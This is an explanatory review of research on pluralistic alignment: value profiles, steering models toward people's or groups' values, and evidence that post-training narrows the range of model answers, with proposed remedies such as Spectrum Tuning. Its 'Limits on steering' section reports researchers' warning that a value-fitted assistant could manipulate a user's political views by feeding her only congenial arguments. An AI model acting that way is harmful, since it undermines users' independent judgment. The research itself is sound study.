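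The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept over 70% of the information on all four large datasets. Demographic traits added little except on OpinionQA, where party and ideology matter a lot. OpinionQA was also the only dataset where profiles were not more informative than demographics. The results on ValuePrism, one of the four, tell us little about people because the researchers treated each of its values, rights and duties as a rater.

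In another dataset, people rated how toxic chatbot conversations were. Sorting the raters into two groups by value profile kept 60% of the useful information. The groups differed mainly in how easily their members took offense. With four groups, each had almost the same mix of ages, ethnicities and other recorded traits, so a demographic label would have missed most of this disagreement.

A profile can't contain more information about a person than the ratings behind it. Its advantage is that the person can read and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether profiles affect predictions in sensible ways by having Gemini match two profiles to two sets of predictions. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, but they had chosen pairs with very different predictions, which made the task easy. They left the question of whether people feel well represented by their profiles to later work.

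Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well models predict an individual's values. They turned the World Values Survey's questions into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 statements that the person had chosen and had it predict the person's choices on 39 other questions. The test had a detailed version and a broad version, which merged similar answers.

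| Method | Broad options | Detailed options |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| World's most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, untrained | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 200 statements, trained | 74.7% | 60.6% |

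Even when given 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o did worse than always picking the world's most common answer. The statements contained useful information, since training the much smaller Llama model on other people's answers raised its score by 20 points, but GPT-4o evidently couldn't make good use of them. Post-training may be one reason, since it can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

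For GPT-4o, demographics were nearly as useful as 50 statements on the broad options and more useful than 200 statements on the detailed ones. Statements were more useful when Jiang and colleagues trained the Llama model on one kind of information and tested it on the same kind. It scored 73.5% with statements and 67.4% with demographics, which is about 8.5 and 2.5 points better than using the world's most common answer. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may need less training to use this information.

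### Feedback from real and synthetic people

To learn a person's preferences from past judgments, developers need many judgments by that person. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains such judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held about 8,000 live conversations with 21 models and rated the responses. Researchers can use PRISM to test whether participants' traits or stated values help predict which responses they prefer.

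PRISM has only about five conversations per person on average. Sorensen and colleagues included it in their comparison, but the results were too noisy to rank the kinds of information with confidence. Participants also wrote their own opening messages, so PRISM can't show what share of a country holds a particular view. Wu and Bodhwani add that people can only rate the responses they see. If no model argued against library fines, a participant who opposes them couldn't show it through her ratings.

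PERSONA, by Louis Castricato and colleagues (2024), replaces human participants with 1,586 invented people, whose profiles combine American census data with added personal quirks. A language model judged 200 pairs of responses on behalf of each persona, 317,200 in total. These judgments are enough to test whether a system adapts its responses to different profiles.

These judgments can't show that real people with those traits would agree. If the judging model associates retired nurses with support for library fines, a system with the same association will score well whatever retired nurses think. The number of personas with a given view also doesn't show how common the view is among real people. PERSONA is useful for developing a steering method, but researchers need real people, such as PRISM's participants, to show that the method is faithful.

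### Setting the strength of a value

Researchers can also steer a model with a list of values, each of which can have its own strength. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (*VALUEFLOW*, 2026) first tested such lists on OpinionQA. For 22 American groups, they used 5% of the data to calculate how strongly each group's answers expressed various values. They then had three open models predict the groups' most common answers.

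The lists raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points over a group label alone, but the gains were uneven. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups and fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regions. The comparison favors the lists because they were based on the groups' real answers.

Their larger experiment tested control over how strongly a response expresses a value. They told ten models to respond as someone who strongly rejects (−2), slightly rejects (−1), slightly holds (+1) or strongly holds (+2) one of 32 values. One of the ten, Gemma 3 27B, also judged every response, including its own, by ranking it among five reference texts with known scores. After three rankings, a statistical model converted the response's positions into a score from −10 to 10.

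Ranking texts was more reliable than rating them with a number. When different models rated the same texts, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value. When they ranked the texts instead, they disagreed in 29% of cases, which is still high.

Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 and Gemma 3 moved the most. A model's default response also limits how far it can move. If that response scores 7 for security, perfect steering can raise the score by only 3 points but can lower it by 17. When the researchers set five values at once, the value at +2 dominated the response. Negative settings mostly weakened a value and seldom reversed it, so models don't follow a detailed list of strengths exactly.

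The scores measure how strongly a text expresses a value, but they don't show that someone who strongly holds the value would have written that text. Steered models could also be compared with people on the choices they make when values conflict. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians and 12 models chose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 medical cases. The study used these choices to estimate the weight each gave to patients' wishes, benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. A hospital could compare a steered model's weights with those of its own doctors. But the estimates depend on labels for which values each recommendation promotes or violates, and physicians who relabeled the cases agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

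### Following an organization's policy

Organizations may also want a model to decide cases for the same reasons they do. Suppose a bank approves customers who have savings, but a model approves customers who own homes. The two will mostly agree if most homeowners have savings, but the model will wrongly reject a tenant who has savings.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested for this by fitting a regression to an organization's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases. Each regression gives a list of weights, $\beta$, for the facts of a case. They compared the lists using cosine similarity:

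$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{model}}}{\|\beta_{\text{org}}\|\,\|\beta_{\text{model}}\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the relative weights are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to be opposed. If the bank gives savings a weight of 3 and home ownership a weight of 1, and the model gives them 1 and 3, the similarity is (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6.

They first used 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The similarity between how the court and each of ten models weighed the facts ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models closer to the court were more accurate (a correlation of 0.85). Telling the models which facts the court weighs most helped some that had matched it poorly. For example, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70.

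The other dataset contains old German decisions on consumer credit. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 9% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 54% and 48%. This shows that models with similar accuracy can follow very different policies. It doesn't show that a model reached the right output by the wrong policy, because all five models tested were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

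In its past decisions, the bank also gave weight to sex, marital status and being a foreign worker. When told the bank's policy, the models relied more on legitimate facts such as the state of the applicant's checking account, but not more on these personal traits. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted discrimination. The evidence is weak because the reported weights are relative, so more weight on one fact tends to mean less on the others. If the models did resist, they followed the bank's policy less faithfully, but that was the better outcome.

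### Limits on steering

Kim and colleagues warn that people could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies. Jiang and colleagues warn that an assistant fitted to a user's values could manipulate the user's political views or weaken their independent thinking. For example, an assistant that knows a resident finds library fines cruel might give her only arguments against them. It could also phrase those arguments in terms of what she cares about most, making them harder to question.

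In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-level system that allows steering only within set limits. National or international rules set limits for everyone, organizations that provide models add their own, and users adjust the model within both. This could block requests to promote violence, but it also gives governments and companies power over which views a model may express. Weller and Barkett want models to follow an organization's policy when it is legitimate and resist it when it isn't, which leaves open who decides what is legitimate.

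Limits on harmful content don't stop an assistant from showing a user only harmless opinions she already holds. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own value profiles, so that they control what the system assumes about them, but a user can edit her profile so that she hears only what she likes. They also propose a few broad profiles shared by many people, to reduce excessive personalization and protect privacy.

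It would also help to let a profile change only which priorities the assistant argues from when asked to make a case, not the facts it gives or how it describes other people's views. Developers can test this by asking what the town thinks about fines, with and without the user's profile, and checking that the answer stays the same.

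## Experiments on how training changes the range of answers

A profile or an instruction can bring out a view only if the model can still express it. Several experiments suggest that post-training weakens this ability and makes a model's answers more alike. To show that post-training is the cause, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. Comparing finished models with people can reveal a gap in their answers, but the gap might come from the text the base model learned from.

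### Base models and their post-trained versions

Sorensen and colleagues ran a small experiment in the paper that defined the three forms of pluralism. They gave base models and their post-trained versions questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-question personality test. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the models' answers and people's, so a lower number means the models answered more like people.

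| Model | US opinions, base | US opinions, post-trained | Personality, base | Personality, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca version | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Llama, Tulu version | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

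The post-trained version's answers were further from people's in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that one of the two OpenAI models they compared is the base of the other. The two Llama versions, Alpaca and Tulu, are more informative because they share a base model. Tulu ended up much further from people's answers than Alpaca did, so the size of the effect depends on how developers do the post-training.

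In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared full responses from Llama 2 7B and its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat, because multiple-choice answers can't show whether a longer response contains several views. They asked each model 434 contested yes-or-no questions, five times each, and used GPT-4 to sort the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model usually took one side, while the Chat model usually presented both. The Chat model's stance also varied less across its five responses to the same question.

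Suppose the base model argues for library fines in three of five answers and against them in the other two, while the Chat model gives nearly the same balanced answer every time. Someone who asks only once learns more from the Chat model, but its answers vary less. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, the Chat model has more Overton pluralism and less distributional pluralism than the base model.

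The Chat model's responses had more room for a second view because they averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model's. Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the Chat model left out. On 50 open-ended questions, the base responses with the most content missing from the Chat model's responses tended to be unhelpful. However, GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and because it is also post-trained, it may undervalue the unusual answers that post-training removes. The ratings in OvertonBench also suggest that a response labeled "both" may satisfy neither side.

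Prompting alone can produce part of the change. When Lake and colleagues put three sample answers in the base model's prompt, its responses became longer, more helpful and more alike, though less so than the Chat model's. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from answering like an assistant.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much models' responses differed in meaning after each stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage. The models gave 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks.

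The experiment used three lines of models, all trained from the same base model. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip the first two training stages and start with reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the variety in the base model's answers remained after training.

| Line | After learning from example responses | After learning from preferences | After reinforcement learning |
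|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in the first stage, when it learned from responses written by only two other models. Instruct learned from more sources and lost more in the second stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters as well as the method. Their comparison can't fully separate the effects of data and method, because Instruct's training started from the Think model as it stood after the first stage. Instruct's 62% is therefore a partial recovery from 38% rather than a smaller loss.

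Reinforcement learning alone removed little variety from the answers, at least with the rewards used for Olmo 3. Telling Olmo 3 Think to answer without its reasoning didn't restore the variety, so the long reasoning did not cause the answers to be alike.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with correct responses only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38% did. This check isn't possible for contested questions, where Think lost the most variety, with a 78% drop on prompts from PRISM.

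The variety of stories fell by 63% in both the Think and Instruct models, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The post-trained models are therefore better for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a teacher who asks for 30 different ones.

### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the clearest evidence that training can reduce steerability, because they did the training themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one fitting each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) to prefer the first end and another copy to prefer the second, keeping everything else the same.

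When the models learned directly from the favored answers, they soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. As training continued, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. The same happened with reward-model training and direct preference optimization, and eventually when the models answered in their own words.

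A model that ignores an instruction to argue for collectivism may be refusing, or it may no longer be able to tell which option is collectivist. To distinguish these explanations, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to name the option that matched a described view. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to identify the matching option, so outright refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

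They then trained the most heavily trained Llama models a little more, this time to name the option that matches each side. Steerability and recognition both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Because these abilities returned so quickly, they were probably suppressed rather than erased. However, the recognition questions are worded like the steering prompts, so the models may have partly learned to handle that kind of prompt.

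These results show what one-sided training can do, but they don't measure how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost. Dierking and colleagues point out that developers usually train for many objectives at once. The researchers' experiment is closest to a case where raters nearly always favor the same side of a question.

### Spectrum Tuning

Training can also widen the range of answers if the data contain several answers to the same question. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compiled such data from more than 40 sources into Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks. Some tasks contain one person's survey answers or preferences, while others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems of one form, or draws from a random distribution. They first used the collection to see what ordinary post-training had damaged in three model families: Gemma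 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiments tested three abilities. The first is in-context steerability, or how well a model uses examples in its prompt to predict the next answer, such as a person's next choice in the World Values Survey. Across 75 comparisons, each covering one model family on one task, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35, significantly raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The harm is therefore specific to tasks where the model has to adapt to new information.

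The second ability is covering the range of valid answers. The researchers asked for 100 responses to each of 22 prompts that have many correct answers, then counted the distinct correct answers. The third is distributional alignment, or how closely a model's probabilities match a known distribution, such as people's answers in GlobalOpinionQA. Across seven datasets and three model families, the post-trained model matched the known distribution less closely than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons.

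Spectrum Tuning is their proposed remedy. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Take a description of a task, followed by examples of its inputs and outputs in random order.
2. Train the model to predict every output from what comes before it, but not to predict the description or the inputs.
3. Leave out the description one time in five, so that the model also learns to work from examples alone.
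4. Go through the data only once, because repetition would teach the model to memorize particular answers.

The first output is the hardest to predict, because the model has seen only the description. It does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. With each further example, it can shift that probability toward, for instance, the answers likely to come from the person who gave the earlier ones.

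The table averages results over the three families, on tasks from sources that the researchers excluded from training. The first row shows the average $-\log p$ for the real answers, as in the study of value profiles, scaled so that Spectrum Tuning scores 1.

| Measure | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on multiple-choice tasks (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
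| Different correct answers in 100, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different correct answers in 100, from a description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from the target distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Base models give few correct answers from a description alone because they often misinterpret the request. Post-trained models interpret it correctly but repeat the same answers. The new method avoided both problems, but its advantage over base models shrinks when they are given examples.

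Much of the decline in the first row comes from overconfidence. On the World Values Survey, post-training lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its prediction error rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Gemma's first choice was correct nearly as often as before, but the model gave that choice far too much probability. Giving the real answer a probability of 1% produces an error of 4.6 on that question, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 50%.

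Because the developers released the base and post-trained versions of each model, these comparisons show the effect of post-training as a whole, but not which part of it caused the harm. The variants that Sorensen and colleagues trained give better evidence about cause. When they kept the format and amount of data the same but replaced the varied tasks with ones that have a single right answer, the divergence was 0.111 instead of 0.086. When they started from the post-trained models instead of the base models, Spectrum Tuning still reduced the divergence to 0.069. Most of the loss was reversible, as in the experiment with one-sided training.

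People also judged responses from the Gemma models. On one set of 100 open-ended prompts, the Spectrum-Tuned version gave more distinct, acceptable responses than either of the other versions. On a second set, it did no better than the base model, perhaps because it often failed to follow instructions such as a word limit. On general ability tests, Spectrum-Tuned models performed about as well as base models and worse than ordinary post-trained ones, so Spectrum Tuning doesn't yet replace ordinary post-training for an assistant.

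### Similarity within and between models

Asking several models won't add much variety if different models also give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this with Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They compared 25 models in detail on 100 of the requests, with 50 responses from each model to each request.

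The researchers compared texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

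Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training, memorization and text written by other models as possible explanations, but their study wasn't designed to find the cause.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues questioned whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. Setting a threshold requires a null, the range of values that would appear if the suspected effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of responses to different requests, which is about 0.1. But two responses to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format, so their similarity will be far above 0.1 even if their ideas have nothing in common.

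Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter null from pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. For a metaphor about time, one response might call time a river and the other a thief. To tell ideas apart, they either had a language model label them or grouped the embeddings. With labels, the median similarity of the pairs was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. With groups, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. A pair above 0.8 may therefore contain two quite different ideas.

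In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of response pairs passed 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs of different ideas. But this doesn't show that models are more alike than people, because people often have the same idea too. In the earlier example of what 100 people use to wipe up ice cream, two random answers match 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). A fair null for human-like variety would include such matches, so it would be higher than one built only from different ideas.

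Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the stricter null. It consists of model responses, so if models share a writing style, that style may raise the null. The researchers tried to collect human responses to three prompts but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

Schaeffer and colleagues' re-analysis of the best-known example is less reassuring about models than their change of null. *Artificial Hivemind* described the models' metaphors for time as two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, the river's share was 90.2%. There is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is at least as repetitive as two groups would be. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most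 other topics would have been weaker evidence that models repeat themselves.

The two groups also disagree about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another version of the paper presents training as one part of a broader approach. The evidence for the claim was that a sampling method meant to increase variety had little effect, which doesn't rule out other methods that leave the model unchanged.

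Schaeffer and colleagues tested one such method, rewording the prompt, using five rewordings on 12 topics and 15 models. The strongest rewording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five spread the responses further apart in the embeddings, and the most common idea became less dominant under the strongest ones. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many of the new responses were hard to assign to any single idea. Rewording clearly changes how models phrase their responses, but there is only weak evidence that it increases the number of ideas in them.

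### Comparisons with human writing

Two studies from 2026 compare models with people on the same prompts. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used two creativity tests and passages of Harry Potter fan fiction. One test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a rope, and the other asks for words with unrelated meanings. They split the human responses into two equal samples. They then used embeddings to measure what share of the first sample had a close match in the second, and what share had one in an equally large set of responses from a model.

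The second human sample provides the null that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked, since it shows how much a group of the same size would cover.

| | Uses for an object | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Models, high randomness | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Models, low randomness | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

More than 90% of the models' responses were close to something a person had written, about the same share as for the second human sample, but they clustered around the most typical human responses. In the fan fiction, the model that Yang and colleagues examined in detail produced text close to passages about well-known characters and places more often than text close to fragmentary prose or passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Combining several models widened the range only a little.

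The models covered fewer uses for an object than the human sample did under every definition of a close match. They covered 21% as many under a strict definition and 60% as many under a loose one.

All five models were post-trained and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The study didn't test their base versions, so it can't show whether post-training caused the gap. A single model may also vary less than a crowd because the crowd has hundreds of writers.

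*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) answers part of that last objection by comparing pairs of different models with pairs of different people answering the same prompt. The models were more alike than the people in 12 of 13 languages, and the average gap was about 9 points on a scale where pairs of people scored 66. This is stronger evidence for a real effect than the original study provided. The pattern is clearly not limited to English, but models often share training data and methods across languages, so finding it in many languages doesn't show what causes it.

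### Views that raters never see

When models give similar responses, they also make the data developers collect for post-training worse, because raters can't choose a view that no response contains. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of replies to a user who is struggling with a loss. If every reply is secular, the data won't show that some people would prefer one that draws on their faith.

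To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four responses to each. Three were written to vary along a dimension of values, and the fourth was a standard response from Llama 3.3 70B. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression.

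In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. Then 21 models answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged which values their responses favored. In English, all the models favored secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

That comparison exaggerates the difference in spread between people and models. People chose from responses that the researchers had deliberately made different, whereas the models wrote their own. Each person's score is also based on only about seven choices per dimension, if the requests were evenly divided. Even if everyone chose at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, chance doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

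Models from several companies share this tendency, so collecting responses from more models doesn't solve the problem. On average, a set of four responses sampled from one model contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasized security 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set.

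They also tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn. An AI judge picked the response from each set that best fit a given value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on those choices. Models trained on choices from ordinary candidates expressed the value hardly more than before, even when the candidates came from 21 models. When the candidates came from the new method, the trained models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

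This experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers well, because one comparison used the same prompts, judge, training methods and model to write the candidates. The same judge also scored the results, so they show that a model can learn the preference, but not that people with traditional values would approve of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on a single prompt. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

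### Adding models or changing the training goal

An early remedy left the main model as it was and gave it helpers. For *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues trained six small models on news and social media posts from the political left, center and right. Each helper comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments differently for each form of pluralism:

- For an Overton answer, it summarizes all the comments.
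- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best fits the requested view and builds on it.
- For a distribution, it answers once with each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each helper by the size of its community.

The researchers tried this with six main models. On average, responses reflected 68.5% more of the values listed in ValuePrism. ChatGPT's accuracy at classifying whether a value supports an action, opposes it or could do either rose from 54% to 69%, averaged over the three answers. Gains on survey data were smaller. ChatGPT identified an American group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1%, and Llama 2 13B improved from 44.8% to 50.8%.

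Developers can add a helper for a neglected community without retraining the main model. But a helper trained on left-leaning news reflects what those outlets publish, and nobody checked whether the outlets' readers recognized their own views in its comments. One of the tests of distributions assumed that a model should split 50–50 on difficult moral choices, without comparing its answers to people's.

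Later remedies mostly change the training data or the training goal. Besides their recognition training, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a term to the usual goal of reward training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first two terms are the usual ones: earn a high reward and stay close to the starting model. In the third, $p$ is how often the model expresses each view, $q$ is how often the developer wants it to, and a smaller $\eta$ enforces the target more strictly. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears, not how the model expresses it. The new shares are

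$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{reward}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

where $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the share that each view would have without the extra term. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred a blunt reply, and training with $\beta = 10$ made the model blunt 98% of the time. With a target of 60% blunt and 40% gentle, the model would be blunt about 90% of the time at $\eta = 10$ and 68% at $\eta = 1$.

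The practical version needs a language model to judge which view each response expresses. Dierking and colleagues have tried it only in two small experiments with one model. In both, the model learned to favor one side of a rewarded dimension while its answers on another dimension moved closer to the target. Because the method measures the share of responses expressing each view across all relevant prompts, not for each prompt, a model could meet a 50–50 target by always taking the individualist side on questions about work and the collectivist side on questions about family.
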